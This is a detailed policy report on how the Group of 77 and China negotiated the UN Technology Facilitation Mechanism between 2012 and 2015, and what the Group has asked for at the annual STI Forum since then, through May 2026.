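# The Group of 77 and China and the UN Technology Facilitation Mechanism

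## What is the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, and who are the Group of 77 and China?

The Technology Facilitation Mechanism is a United Nations arrangement for helping developing countries get and use technology to pursue the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that governments set for 2030. Governments decided to establish it in July 2015, in paragraph 123 of the Addis Ababa Action Agenda, the outcome of a UN conference on financing for development. They launched it that September, in paragraph 70 of the 2030 Agenda, the plan that contains the goals. It consists of a team of UN agencies, ten outside advisers, an annual forum and an online platform.

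The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiate jointly at the UN, mainly on economic and development questions. It campaigned for a technology mechanism for years before 2015, and it speaks at the annual forum, where artificial intelligence (AI) has become a subject of debate. What it can get there depends on how it arrives at a position and on what the two 2015 paragraphs allow.

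### How 134 countries come to speak through one delegation

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group on 15 June 1964 with a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) in Geneva. Membership has since grown, but the Group kept its original name for its historic significance, according to its website. In *60 years of Contribution of the Group of 77 and China*, Li and Danish (2024), who write for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, give a sympathetic account of the founding from the South's perspective. They write that most of these states had just won independence or were still winning it, many lived from selling raw materials at poor prices, and none could on its own influence the institutions that rich countries dominated. The Group now includes 134 of the UN's 193 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in the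 General Assembly when they vote together.

The words "and China" reflect China's unusual position. The Group's website lists China as an ordinary member, but the Chinese government insists that it is not one. Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues (2024) interviewed UN delegates from North and South for *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue*. They see this ambiguous status as an advantage for China, which can shape the Group's positions without being formally obliged to follow them. Politically, China is less free, because it also wants to speak for the developing world.

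A different country chairs the Group each year, and the position rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The region whose turn it is informally agrees on a candidate, the Group's foreign ministers confirm the choice by acclamation, and the new chair takes over in mid-January. Iraq, the chair for 2025, handed over to Uruguay on 14 January 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief* (2026). The Group also has chapters in Geneva, Rome, Vienna and other UN cities, each with its own chair. The technology forum meets in New York, and the New York chair speaks for the Group there.

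The chair is a spokesman and cannot decide anything alone. The Group's formal rule since 1979 has been consensus, which in practice means that a position stands once nobody objects. Delegates have to be in the room to object. Baumann and colleagues found that the Group has no system for written comments, generally holds no virtual meetings and shares no minutes, and that the negotiator for a given subject is whoever volunteers. Their interviewees put the number of countries really engaged in making decisions at ten, 15, or "less than 30". Novoselova and Baumann (2026), in *Die G77 und der schwierige globale Dialog in den UN*, give the same range and cite an interviewee who considers the rest a silent majority. Positions used to be prepared in a more orderly way. An older Group of 77 page describes a now-defunct working group, started in 1974 with nine countries from each region, that studied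 questions in depth before the full membership took them up.

Small diplomatic missions suffer most from this. One delegate from a small country told Baumann and colleagues that the Group's regular coordination meetings alone would take up half of her working week. Another interviewee recalled a delegate who had complained, "I can't argue with G77 colleagues on artificial intelligence", because he had neither a position from his capital nor a sound analysis of the subject. These interviews were anonymous and mostly about the General Assembly, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. *Powerful but dysfunctional?* (Baumann and Novoselova, 2026) also finds limited inclusiveness and dominance by a few members, but it is by the same researchers and so is not much of an independent check. Still, these findings are a reason to read the Group's statements carefully. A sentence on AI in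 the Group's name shows that no member blocked it, but it does not show that all 134 governments wanted it. The same is true of the Group's annual ministerial declaration. The 2025 declaration had 439 paragraphs, which Novoselova and Baumann attribute partly to members backing one another's causes to win support for their own.

Members also speak for themselves and for smaller groupings to which they belong. At the ministerial session of the 2026 forum, for example, Uruguay spoke for the Group, Bangladesh for the least developed countries and Rwanda for the landlocked developing countries, while China, Colombia, Kenya, South Africa and many other developing countries spoke for themselves. Similarly, in the run-up to the September 2015 summit, South Africa welcomed the new goals on behalf of the Group, and the Maldives, Jamaica and Paraguay did so on behalf of small islands, the Caribbean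 and landlocked countries respectively. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN negotiations, the delegations that specifically welcomed the mechanism that day were Brazil, Egypt and India. Only a statement that the chair makes in the Group's name is a position of the Group, so a speech by Kenya or China is evidence of what that country wants rather than of the Group's position.

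### The parts of the mechanism

Paragraph 70 of the United Nations 2030 Agenda repeats paragraph 123 of the Addis Ababa Action Agenda almost word for word. Both documents are part of General Assembly resolutions, which carry political commitments but are not treaties. Both paragraphs name an inter-agency task team, a forum and an online platform as the mechanism's three components. The text describes the ten advisers as working with the task team, but the UN web page on the mechanism counts them as a fourth component.

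The inter-agency task team brings together the parts of the UN system that deal with technology. Eight bodies formed it: the Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), the economic department of the UN Secretariat; UNCTAD; the World Bank; and the UN bodies for the environment, industrial development, education and science, telecommunications, and intellectual property. Any other UN agency, fund or programme may join. DESA first chaired the team with the UN Environment Programme, IISD reported at the time. DESA and UNCTAD now coordinate it. The team's task is to promote "coordination, coherence and cooperation" within the UN on science, technology and innovation (STI), particularly to strengthen capacity building, and to prepare the forum and the platform. Neither paragraph names a body that the team must report to. In practice, DESA reports on the team to the forum, and one of DESA's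 branches serves as secretariat for the whole mechanism.

The ten advisers come from civil society, the private sector and the scientific community. The UN Secretary-General appoints them for two-year terms. Governments have no seats among them, so the Group has none either. The advisers help the task team prepare the forum and the platform and may propose how both should work, but they make no binding decisions. In 2026 they led the substantive work on the forum's thematic sessions and drafted short science briefs for them. The text sets out no reporting line for the advisers beyond their appointment by the Secretary-General.

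The STI Forum, the public-facing part of the mechanism, meets once a year for two days. The President of the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) convenes it, and two member states co-chair it. Governments, companies, scientists and civil society all take part. Its mandate is to provide a venue for "interaction, matchmaking and the establishment of networks", to identify technology needs and gaps, and to "help to facilitate" the development, transfer and dissemination of relevant technologies. The forum can host discussions and introduce participants to each other, but it cannot allocate money or instruct an agency, and it adopts no resolutions. It passes its results to the High-level Political Forum, the annual UN meeting that reviews progress on the goals.

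Under the two paragraphs, the online platform is to map existing STI initiatives inside and outside the UN and serve as a gateway to information about them, including lessons learned and open-access scientific publications. The task team and the ten advisers develop the platform, which is now called 2030 Connect. The UN web page describes all parts of the mechanism as operational, but a draft resolution from the 79th session of the UN General Assembly, which opened in 2024, still looked forward to the platform's "expanded operationalization", a phrase that implies the platform should do more.

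Two other bodies have confusingly similar names. The UN Technology Bank is a separate institution only for the least developed countries. In July 2015 it was still a proposal with a target date of 2017, and governments asked only for "synergies" between it and the Technology Facilitation Mechanism. The Technology Mechanism belongs to the UN climate convention and deals with climate technology. The Addis Ababa text lists it among existing initiatives in paragraph 122, then creates the Technology Facilitation Mechanism in paragraph 123.

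### The year's cycle and the Co-Chairs' summary

Each year's preparations begin in New York, where the task team and the advisers draw up a programme and DESA briefs governments on its plans. IISD (2016) reported that delegates at one early briefing, on 5 February 2016, were already worried about a lack of funding. The theme follows the High-level Political Forum, which considers themes for later forums with expert advice from the task team. In 2026 the focus was therefore on water, energy, industry, cities and partnerships, the goals due for review that July.

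The ECOSOC President then appoints the two co-chairs, who for 2026 were the ambassadors of Zambia and Austria. This paired a member of the Group with a European state, but co-chairs run the meeting for everyone and do not represent a bloc. The forum took place on 6 and 7 May, with side events the day before. Thirty-four speakers addressed the ministerial session, and 420 stakeholders registered, in addition to more than a hundred representatives of member states. In June the United Nations published the co-chairs' text as an official document, *Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026). The ECOSOC President sent it to the High-level Political Forum, which met from 7 to 15 July.

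The Co-Chairs' summary is the forum's only formal result, and it binds nobody because governments neither negotiate its wording nor adopt it. Under paragraph 123, the two co-chairs write "a summary of discussions" as "an input" to the July meeting. The 2026 summary opens with a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the co-chairs or the governments they represent.

The Co-Chairs' summary has a lower status than the output of ECOSOC's annual forum on financing for development, which under paragraph 86 of the 2030 Agenda sends "intergovernmentally agreed conclusions and recommendations" to the July meeting. Those conclusions are not law, but delegations have negotiated them line by line, and the Group can later quote them to a government that accepted them. With a Co-Chairs' summary, the Group can show only that somebody raised a point. The 2026 summary, for instance, lists technology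 transfer and concessional financing among the things that "remain important for strengthening capacities", without specifying who considers them important, who should provide them or by when.

The next stage, review at the High-level Political Forum, does not make the STI summary binding either. The reviews are voluntary under paragraphs 74 and 84 of the 2030 Agenda, and the summary only informs them. A summary can still be useful to the Group because it puts a demand into an official UN document and may supply wording that the Group can repeat in other negotiations. Only other forums can turn that demand into a commitment.

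### What the mandate leaves out

The text omits three things that a developing country might expect from a body with this name. The first is money. Paragraph 123 creates no fund and provides that the task team "will draw on existing resources", meaning the budgets and staff that the agencies already have. Any programme beyond that needs a donor.

The mechanism also has no power over patents. The two paragraphs mention intellectual property only in the name of the World Intellectual Property Organization, one of the task team's founding members. In paragraph 116 of the Addis Ababa text, governments recognise the importance of "adequate, balanced and effective protection" of intellectual property rights, in full respect of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). They also recognise patent pools, in which owners license their patents together, but only voluntary ones. The omission was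 deliberate. 2030 Spotlight (2019), a critical review of progress on the goals, reports that developed countries opposed a new institution and argued that the WTO already dealt with intellectual property. The review calls the resulting mandate "deliberately nebulous at best". That is a fair description of the text on technology transfer, where the strongest verb is "help to facilitate", but too harsh for the parts that set up the forum and the platform, which set out procedure quite exactly.

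The third omission is a duty to transfer technology, which means passing it on together with the know-how and the rights to use it. Every general commitment to promote technology transfer in the Addis Ababa text includes the words "on mutually agreed terms", so a company can decline to license a product and a government can decline to let it leave the country. The Group has long sought "concessional and preferential terms", which are more favourable than the market's. Paragraph 120 of the Addis Ababa text and target 17.7 of the 2030 Agenda use that phrase, but they commit governments only to encourage or promote such transfers, on terms still to be "as mutually agreed", and they cover only environmentally sound technologies. The Group could invoke these provisions for an AI model or a data centre only if it counted as an environmentally sound technology.

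## How did the Group win the mechanism, and what did it give up?

The Group won the mechanism in a little over three years, from the run-up to the Rio+20 conference of June 2012 to the Addis Ababa conference of July 2015. It first asked for a funded body under the General Assembly, but ended with a mechanism that had no money of its own. Much of the record of the negotiations comes from Third World Network (TWN), an advocacy organisation that sides with developing countries. Its reporters quote the draft texts at length, but their accounts of closed meetings often rest on unnamed sources.

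### Rio+20: the Group asks for a mechanism and gets a study

Rio+20, the UN Conference on Sustainable Development, met in Rio de Janeiro twenty years after the Earth Summit there. During preparatory talks in New York, the Group proposed an international mechanism under the General Assembly to close the technology gap between developed and developing countries. Raman's *Developed countries backtrack on technology transfer* quotes the text, which said the mechanism would promote, implement and monitor concrete actions, with "stable, adequate and predictable financial contributions". The United States, Japan, Canada and the EU wanted to delete a similar proposal elsewhere in the draft. The United States, Japan and Canada also wanted to delete a much milder paragraph by the co-chairs of the talks, who had suggested only that UN bodies identify options for a mechanism "consistent with existing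 patent protection systems".

The same governments were contesting the word "transfer". According to Raman, the United States, the EU, Canada and Australia wanted it out of the title of the technology section. Where the word stayed, the United States wanted it to read "voluntary transfer on mutually agreed terms and conditions". Diplomats on the other side pointed to two earlier UN plans, Agenda 21 of 1992 and the Johannesburg Plan of Implementation of 2002, in which governments had committed to promoting transfer "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". They took this to mean that the transfer itself was already a commitment and only the favourable terms needed agreement. The grammar gives that reading some support, but the plans commit governments only to promoting transfer, not to carrying it out.

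Lim reports in *G77 and China table new proposal on finance and technology* that by 15 June the Group had withdrawn its demand that developed countries provide more than $30 billion a year for 2013–17, rising to $100 billion a year from 2018. The United States had replied to the demand by saying that Rio+20 was not a "pledging" conference. The Group also circulated a shorter text on technology, in which governments would ask the Secretary-General for recommendations on an "international technology facilitation mechanism" for clean technologies. It did not mention funding and no longer placed the mechanism under the General Assembly.

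The dispute over patents peaked in a small closed meeting on 18 June. The Group wanted the conference to consider how intellectual property affects access to environmentally sound technologies. According to unnamed sources in TWN's *Tough fight over means of implementation*, the United States argued that this would amount to rewriting TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and that anything short of voluntary transfer on mutually agreed terms implied coercion. It added that it wanted access to technologies too, and did not see why only developing countries should get preferential terms. The final text has no paragraph on patents. It repeats the Johannesburg wording on the terms of transfer and, at American insistence, takes note of the "further evolution of discussions and agreements" since then.

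The Group's request for a mechanism survived as paragraph 273. In it, governments asked UN agencies to "identify options for a facilitation mechanism" for clean and environmentally sound technologies, and asked the Secretary-General to make recommendations to the next session of the General Assembly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN negotiations, listed considering those recommendations among the tasks that Rio+20 left to the Assembly. Governments had commissioned only a study, so the Group overstated the paragraph when it later described it as a decision to establish a mechanism. Still, the study gave the Group grounds to raise the matter again every year.

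### From one recommendation to four options

The UN Secretary-General's first report, *Options for a facilitation mechanism* (2012, A/67/348), supported the Group's position. According to IISD's summary, the Secretary-General recommended a global mechanism directed by the new High-level Political Forum, with DESA as its secretariat. He also proposed four supporting networks, including one of science foundations and one of business incubators. The analysis "leaves no doubt" that such a mechanism is needed, according to a passage that the South Centre later quoted in slides on a UN website.

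The Secretary-General suggested that a working group of governments next settle the institutional details. A DESA director presented this proposal to the Assembly's economic committee in November 2012 and added that the decision rested with member states. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 23rd meeting* (2012), the Arab Group welcomed the working group that day, while Algeria, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called only in general terms for technology transfer.

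No working group followed, because some countries wanted more discussion first. Governments settled on four one-day workshops instead. On 20 June 2013, after the workshops, the Group submitted the fullest written account of what it wanted. G77 and China (2013) argued that about 70 per cent of the world's research and development spending still took place in developed countries, and that the UN's own capacity building was fragmented and largely uncoordinated. It added that work on technology transfer at the WTO, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the climate convention had not produced significant results. The Group therefore wanted one mechanism to cover the whole life of a technology, from research and demonstration to its spread in the market.

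The paper lists sixteen functions. They include assessing countries' needs, supporting joint research, coordinating UN agencies and helping countries that are too remote or too small to develop technology alone. To carry them out, the Group proposed:

- a technology development fund;
- a network of technology transfer and information centres;
- public-private partnerships on licensing;
- training programmes and knowledge platforms;
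- a management structure inside the UN, with regional and national units.

The mechanism would report to the High-level Political Forum. The paper is inconsistent on patents. One function is to address patent constraints "pragmatically", through voluntary approaches, while another is to encourage a "more lenient" intellectual property regime. The last idea on the list, talks between governments on transferring publicly owned or funded technologies, is more practical. It would have avoided much of the dispute over private property, but governments did not include it in the mandate they agreed in 2015.

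The Secretary-General's second report, *Options for facilitating the development, transfer and dissemination* (A/68/310), was a setback. IISD (2013) describes three sets of proposals in it: steps that needed no institutional reform, steps that countries could take voluntarily, and ideas from the workshops that not everyone accepted. The third set included a regular UN forum on technology and the global mechanism, which the Secretary-General had recommended a year earlier.

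The Assembly responded with four more days of talks, the "structured dialogues" of 2014. Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil and Paul Seger of Switzerland moderated them, which put a leading supporter of the mechanism beside a diplomat from a country with strong patent interests. At the third dialogue, on 4 June, the Group repeated its design of 2013, fund included, and asked for the mechanism to sit under the High-level Political Forum with DESA servicing it. IISD (2014) reports three objections:

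- The EU said the talks so far had not shown a widely acknowledged need that a new mechanism would meet. In its view, successful transfer depended on finance, education, investment and sound regulation, including of intellectual property.
- The United States preferred better information sharing and a decentralised structure that each country could adapt.
- Japan asked what a new mechanism would add to the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which already existed under the climate convention, and said it could not discuss establishing one until it had an answer.

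Japan's question was reasonable while the talks covered only clean technology, where there was real overlap. It is a much weaker objection to a mechanism that also covers health, farming and industry.

For the last dialogue, on 23 July, the moderators set out four options. Governments could build an online platform to map existing work, improve coordination between existing bodies, commission more analysis of needs and gaps, or establish a full UN mechanism. The full mechanism matched the Group's design on almost every item, and Bolivia, speaking for the Group, supported a mechanism that included the other three options. According to IISD (2014), the EU saw merit in the platform and in better coordination, said that other bodies were already analysing needs, and called the full mechanism "premature". The United States, Japan, Canada and Australia took similar positions. Australia added that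 there was neither a mandate nor a consensus for a UN mechanism, and the wording of paragraph 273 supports its claim about the mandate.

Japan also said that governments had no right to decide on the transfer of technology and could not make private firms hand over their most advanced products. This objection is serious because most governments cannot simply order a company to share what it owns. The ETC Group, which campaigns on the risks of new technologies, replied that the military, universities and public research centres had developed most key innovations. Even if that is correct, it does not settle who owns the resulting patents, but it does strengthen the case for starting with publicly funded technology, as the Group of 77 had suggested the year before.

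Seger concluded that governments agreed on the platform and on coordination, and proposed going ahead with both while talks continued on the rest. By the end of the year, UN agencies had formed an informal working group on an online platform, according to IISD's *UN Establishes Inter-agency Working Group on Global Technology Platform* (2014). The UN General Assembly addressed the larger question in a procedural resolution, *Four one-day structured dialogues on possible arrangements for a facilitation mechanism* (2014), which it adopted without a vote on 15 September. Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States had all doubted in July that such a resolution would add anything. With the resolution, IISD reported, the Assembly aimed to reach a conclusion within a year, as part of the negotiations on the new development goals. That probably helped the Group, which had argued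 since 2013 that progress on goals should depend on progress on finance, technology and capacity building. It could now make that argument in a negotiation that every government wanted to finish.

### What targets 17.6 and 17.7 reveal about the two disputes

By then a separate working group had drafted the goals. Its draft of target 17.6 calls for more "cooperation on and access to" science, technology and innovation, and for knowledge sharing "on mutually agreed terms". It names "a global technology facilitation mechanism when agreed" as one of the means. The words "when agreed" let developing countries get the mechanism into the goals, because other governments could accept the target and still refuse the mechanism. The 2030 Agenda, which governments adopted after the Addis Ababa deal, omits "when agreed" from the target.

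Target 17.6 covers every kind of technology, but it calls for cooperation and does not contain the word "transfer". Target 17.7 includes the word, but only for environmentally sound technologies. Neither target therefore gave developing countries wording on transfer that covered all technologies.

The choice of word mattered because "transfer" implies that someone who holds a technology passes it on, so a developing country can ask afterwards whether that happened, while "cooperation" can mean a workshop or a joint database. In *Discussion begins on technology facilitation mechanism in post-2015 agenda*, Sengupta writes for TWN that resistance from developed countries had confined the talks to "technology cooperation". She attributes the resistance to their fear of having to dilute intellectual property standards.

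Sengupta blames developed countries for limiting their commitments to environmental matters, and says that the Rio+20 document never explicitly sets that limit. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 273, which refers to "clean and environmentally sound technologies". The Group's own text of 15 June 2012 also referred to "clean technologies", so the Group had helped to write the limit it was trying to remove.

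### The positions of April 2015

Governments discussed the mechanism again on 22 April 2015, in a joint session of the talks on the new goals and development finance. Sengupta's report is the closest account of that day. South Africa, speaking for the Group, said "we do not need another round of discussions" on whether a mechanism was needed. The Group wanted the mechanism to be under the UN, cover all 17 goals, and have the development, transfer and dissemination of technologies as its core function. It asked for the first draft of the new agenda to include the mechanism's mandate, functions and institutional arrangement.

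The Group also made concessions. It accepted the moderators' 2014 recommendations of an online platform, better UN coordination and analysis of needs as the mechanism's initial functions. It said that it was not there to consider "broader systemic or regulatory issues", which it left to the financing conference. Sengupta mentions no request by the Group for the fund it had sought in 2013 and 2014. The African Group, through Liberia, did ask for an innovation fund, so some members still wanted funding.

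Patriota explained that Brazil was leaving patents aside, although he considered the intellectual property regime central. He thought a debate on it would go nowhere, because the opposition was strong and the subject technical, and would scare off companies the mechanism needed. He preferred to begin with mapping and with technologies that were already free of patents. He still insisted that the mechanism cover socially and economically useful technologies as well as green ones. He also disputed that private firms create all technology and bear its cost, since states pay for much of the education and research behind it. Seger replied to critics of patents that "taking away their IPRs and expropriating them does not work".

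India was less willing to drop the subject. It said that concerns about intellectual property should not make technology transfer taboo, and asked for more time on the issue. It also saw no need for another mapping exercise, because several UN agencies were already doing one. It wanted to discuss what the mechanism would do and who would oversee it.

Among the developed countries, the EU had moved furthest since calling the full mechanism premature. It was ready to work on the platform, UN coordination and capacity building, and it accepted that a broad approach was in line with Rio+20. The UK said it already spent 3 per cent of its aid budget on research, made the results of its centrally funded research free to read, and was the largest donor to the $5.5 billion Clean Technology Fund. It added that upper-middle-income countries were increasingly innovators themselves, so technology sharing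 was no longer only between North and South. France offered a list of possible elements, including mapping, local incentives, capacity building and partnerships with companies and universities, on condition that nobody questioned intellectual property rights.

The United States remained the closest to refusing a mechanism. It said that there "remains no consensus among member states for a facilitation mechanism" and that the Assembly President's report on the dialogues was not a consensus document. It argued that developing countries differ widely in their needs and legal systems. It wanted the financing talks to cover technology alongside other means of carrying out the goals, with no "special treatment". At that stage, the financing talks offered no mechanism. Macharia Kamau of Kenya, who co-chaired the talks on the goals, suggested informal discussions before July. Brazil, India and Egypt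 strongly backed him.

### The deal in Addis Ababa

Less than three months later, the mechanism was included in the outcome of the financing conference, the setting the United States had preferred. The ETC Group gives the most detailed account of how this happened, in EnviroNews Nigeria's *UN moves towards a technology early listening system*. The ETC Group is a campaigning organisation that took part in the negotiation and claims some of the credit for the result. It says the Group of 77 and China, "led by Brazil, India and Egypt", overcame strong opposition from rich countries, led by Japan, the United States and the UK. France, which was about to host the Paris climate conference, brokered the final text with Brazil.

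Other records support the ETC Group's account of which countries led. The same three countries had pushed for informal talks in April and specifically welcomed the mechanism in September. Japanese and American resistance is also well documented. The ETC Group is the main source for the claims that the UK was a leading opponent and that France acted as a broker, although France's April list is consistent with that role.

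The ETC Group says opponents resisted the mechanism because they feared that rich countries would come under pressure to finance technology transfer through a new UN body, that the UN would take up intellectual property, and that a UN forum would scrutinise the social and environmental effects of new technologies. A comparison with the Group of 77's demands shows that the final text gave opponents little reason to worry about the first two.

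| | What the Group asked for | What it got in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clean technologies (June 2012), later technologies for all 17 goals | Technologies for all 17 goals |
| Functions | Support from research to market, including joint research, needs assessment and transfer | Coordination of UN agencies, an annual forum, an online platform |
| Governing body | The General Assembly (2012), then the High-level Political Forum | None named; the forum's summary goes to the High-level Political Forum |
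| Money | Predictable contributions (2012), then a technology development fund (2013–14) | No fund; the agencies' existing resources |
| Patents | A look at their effect on access (2012), then voluntary approaches and a more lenient regime (2013) | No role |

The Group won outright only on scope. It also got the word "transfer" into the forum's mandate for technologies of every kind, which the draft targets had not included, but it had to accept the weak verb "help to facilitate". In substance, the 2015 mechanism consists of the three lesser options of July 2014 under the name of the fourth, plus the annual forum that had lacked general support in 2013. The United States could accept in July 2015 what it had said in April had no consensus, most likely because the Group had already stopped insisting on most of what its opponents would not give.

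Neth Daño, the ETC Group's Asia director, called the annual forum a real breakthrough but expected the resources, cobbled together from existing budgets, to be inadequate. There was soon a small sign that she was right. When UN agencies wanted an independent technical assessment for the online platform, they looked for firms that would do it for free, according to Global Policy Watch (2016).

She also warned against efforts to turn the mechanism into a marketplace where business sells new technologies to developing countries. Her worry had a precedent in the Rio+20 talks, where, Raman reports, Switzerland proposed replacing "enhanced access" to technologies for developing countries with "enhanced market access" for the technologies in those countries. The forum's "matchmaking" mandate does not rule out such a marketplace, since a match can be a commercial sale.

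## What has the Group asked for at the STI Forum, and what has it got?

At the STI Forum, the Group has mostly kept asking for money and for technology on concessional (better than market) terms, neither of which it got in 2015. In 2019 and 2023 it also asked for funding for the mechanism, but in May 2026 it did not mention the mechanism. UN agencies have used the mechanism to help some governments with planning, to run an annual showcase for inventors and, most recently, to start a study of what keeps technologies from spreading, none of which amounts to technology transfer on concessional terms.

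The Group's statements are available for the forums of 2016 to 2019, 2023 and 2026. In 2020, when Guyana chaired the Group, the pandemic forced the UN to defer the forum, according to the United Nations' *Remarks at Ministerial session 6th Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation* (2021). No text has been found for 2021, 2022, 2024 or 2025, when Guinea, Pakistan, Uganda and Iraq held the chair. The Group may well have spoken in those years, so the dates when a demand appears or disappears are approximate.

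### The demands, year by year

Thailand spoke for the Group at the first forum, in June 2016, and praised the meeting for bringing together governments, companies and scientists (Group of 77 and China, *Intervention by H.E. Mr. Virachai Plasai*, 2016). A year later, the Group of 77 and China (2017) recalled that it had recognised STI in 2016 as one of the "most transformative means" of achieving sustainable development. The table compares the main demands from 2017 onwards. Its 2017 entry relies on a news report, Inter Press Service's *Developing Nations Seek Access to Science, Technology & Innovation* (2017), which may be incomplete.

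| Year and chair | Transfer on concessional terms | More aid | Unilateral economic measures | The mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Ecuador | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Named; no funding request reported |
| 2018, Egypt | Yes | Only to help people from the South attend the forum | Not mentioned | Named; wants the online platform working |
| 2019, Palestine | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Named; wants money for its mandate, including the platform |
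| 2023, Cuba | Yes | Yes | Listed as an obstacle | Named; wants money for its mandate |
| 2026, Uruguay | Yes | Yes | Urges states to refrain from them | Not named |

The request for technology transfer has hardly changed. Its wording goes back to Agenda 21, but the Group leaves off the final phrase, "as mutually agreed". Since 2019 it has also not mentioned environmentally sound technologies in this context. In 2018 Egypt had asked first for technologies in general and then for environmentally sound ones. The Group is therefore asking for considerably more than governments agreed to encourage in 2015. The request has also become less specific. The Group proposed talks on publicly funded technology in its 2013 paper, but its statements since 2018 do not name a technology, a supplier or a price, so developed countries can listen to the request every year without having to refuse anything.

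The Group has been almost as consistent on aid. The Group of 77 and China (2019) complained that aid for science and technology in "countries in special situations", a UN term that covers the least developed and landlocked countries among others, had stayed at about the same level for a decade. Total aid then fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, as the Group of 77 and China (2026) told ECOSOC's financing forum in April. That figure does not show aid for technology separately, but such aid seems unlikely to have grown much.

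The Group also raises digital infrastructure and skills every time, though its emphasis has changed somewhat. In 2018 it asked for rapid, universal and affordable access to communications technology. In 2023 it warned that slow broadband would widen existing inequalities, and in 2026 it also asked for national institutions able to design digital policies for local needs.

The Group has raised its opposition to unilateral economic measures, in practice mainly sanctions, at some STI Forums but not others. As chair in 2023, Cuba, which has been under an American embargo for decades, included "unilateral coercive measures" in a long list of obstacles. Uruguay, which faces no such embargo, went further as chair in 2026 and urged states not to adopt measures that breach international law and hold back science and technology. The Group had made a similar appeal at the financing forum two weeks earlier,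 so the concern was not just one chair's.

Other subjects varied with the country chairing the Group. Ecuador raised tax evasion, traditional knowledge and the UN Technology Bank, while Palestine spoke about financial technology and the cost of sending money home. Egypt made frontier technologies a priority for its year as chair.

### Money for the mechanism

Egypt gave the mechanism the most attention. In the Group of 77 and China's *Intervention by Dr. Mohamed Omar Gad* (2018), it said the Group had been a key supporter of the idea even before 2015. It repeated an "urgent call" by the Group's ministers in 2017 for the online platform to start working, and asked for more financial support so that officials and innovators from the South could attend.

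Yet in the same speech Egypt cited the ministers' description of a different body, the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, as the UN's "torch-bearer" in this field. The commission is much older than the mechanism, and governments negotiate resolutions there. So the Group did not treat the mechanism as the UN's leading body on technology, even while pressing for it to work properly.

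In 2019 the Group then asked for money, citing an "urgent need for allocation of financing" for the mechanism's mandate, including the platform. Its 2023 statement repeated the sentence almost word for word but left out the platform (Group of 77 and China, 2023). Neither statement named a sum or a donor. In its statements since 2018, the Group has accepted the 2015 terms and asked only for the means to carry them out. It has not asked for a stronger mandate, such as a role in patents or a duty on anyone to transfer technology.

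The Group's drafters reuse old texts, which makes the omission in 2026 easier to see. In 2023 the Group called capacity building "fundamental for the progress of the developing countries", and the sentence about financing the mechanism came next. In May 2026 it used nearly the same phrase about technology transfer, and the sentence about the mechanism was gone. The United Nations transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, ends without the usual thanks, and organisers cut off speakers for groups after four minutes, so a closing passage may be missing. But the Group of 77 and China (2026) did not name the mechanism in its written statement to the preparatory briefing either. (The Group dates that briefing 4 March. The Group of 77 and China text on the UN site has 4 February, probably by mistake, since a press notice from Zambia's UN mission, *Zambia and Austria lead global preparations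 for 11th UN STI Forum* (2026), is dated 5 March.)

The Group may still be interested but pursuing the matter in the General Assembly, where governments negotiate the text. In October 2025 Iraq submitted a 14-page draft resolution there on the Group's behalf, *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (United Nations, 2025). Assembly resolutions can direct the mechanism. One from January 2022 contained guidance for its work, according to eTrade for all's *7th Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation* (2022).

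### The Havana summit and what came of it

The Group's heads of state and government set out its position on STI at a summit in Havana on 15 and 16 September 2023, which Cuba had announced at that year's forum. The summit produced the Group of 77 and China's *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023). The Group now cites the summit regularly. In March 2026, for example, it recalled that its leaders had stressed the "indispensable role" of STI in making economies more diverse, competitive and resilient.

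The declaration binds nobody outside the Group, so its effect depends on the follow-up at the UN. Prensa Latina's *G77+China agrees to declare a science, technology, innovation day* (2023) reports plans for an international day and for a high-level meeting on action to meet developing countries' needs. Members also urged UN agencies, funds and programmes to do more to help developing countries strengthen their technology institutions and policies. Prensa Latina is a Cuban state news agency that was reporting on its own government's summit, but later UN records confirm that the day and a meeting took place.

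In resolution 78/259, the General Assembly proclaimed 16 September the International Day of Science, Technology and Innovation for the South. The Group of 77 and China (2025) marked it with an event in New York, which the United Nations' *Remarks at G-77 and China Event on the International Day of Science* describe as the first commemoration. The presidents of the General Assembly and ECOSOC did not convene the joint special meeting until 5 May 2026, the day before the forum and more than two and a half years after Havana. The Group welcomed the meeting as an outcome of the summit.

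By then the subject had shifted, and the title was "From Digital Inclusion to Innovation: Advancing Science, Technology and Youth Entrepreneurship for Development". Young innovators presented their ideas, and speakers described barriers that many people still face, such as limited access to finance and technology. The United Nations summary of the forum mentions discussion of digital divides, financing and capacity building, but no decision. The Group can get its subject onto the UN calendar, but the follow-up contains little, if anything, that would change technology prices or aid budgets.

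### The forum of May 2026

Uruguay delivered the Group's statement in the ministerial session on 6 May. The Group asked for more investment in digital infrastructure, education and training, for faster transfer of technology, and for partnerships between North and South. It urged developed countries to meet their aid commitments and to give more for science and technology. It also welcomed the "Davos Agreement", according to the transcript, which is apparently a mishearing of the Sevilla Commitment, the outcome of the fourth UN conference on financing for development, held in 2025.

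Lesotho, Oman and the least developed countries aligned themselves with the Group. The smaller groupings supplied figures that the Group's statement lacked. Bangladesh said that in 2024 only 35 per cent of people in the least developed countries had internet access, against 93 per cent in high-income countries. Rwanda said that a mobile broadband signal covered 86 per cent of people in landlocked developing countries but only 39 per cent used the internet. Rwanda's figures support the Group's emphasis on skills, because the network already reaches most of the people in those countries who are offline. Rwanda also cited electricity, regulation and a lack of relevant content as obstacles.

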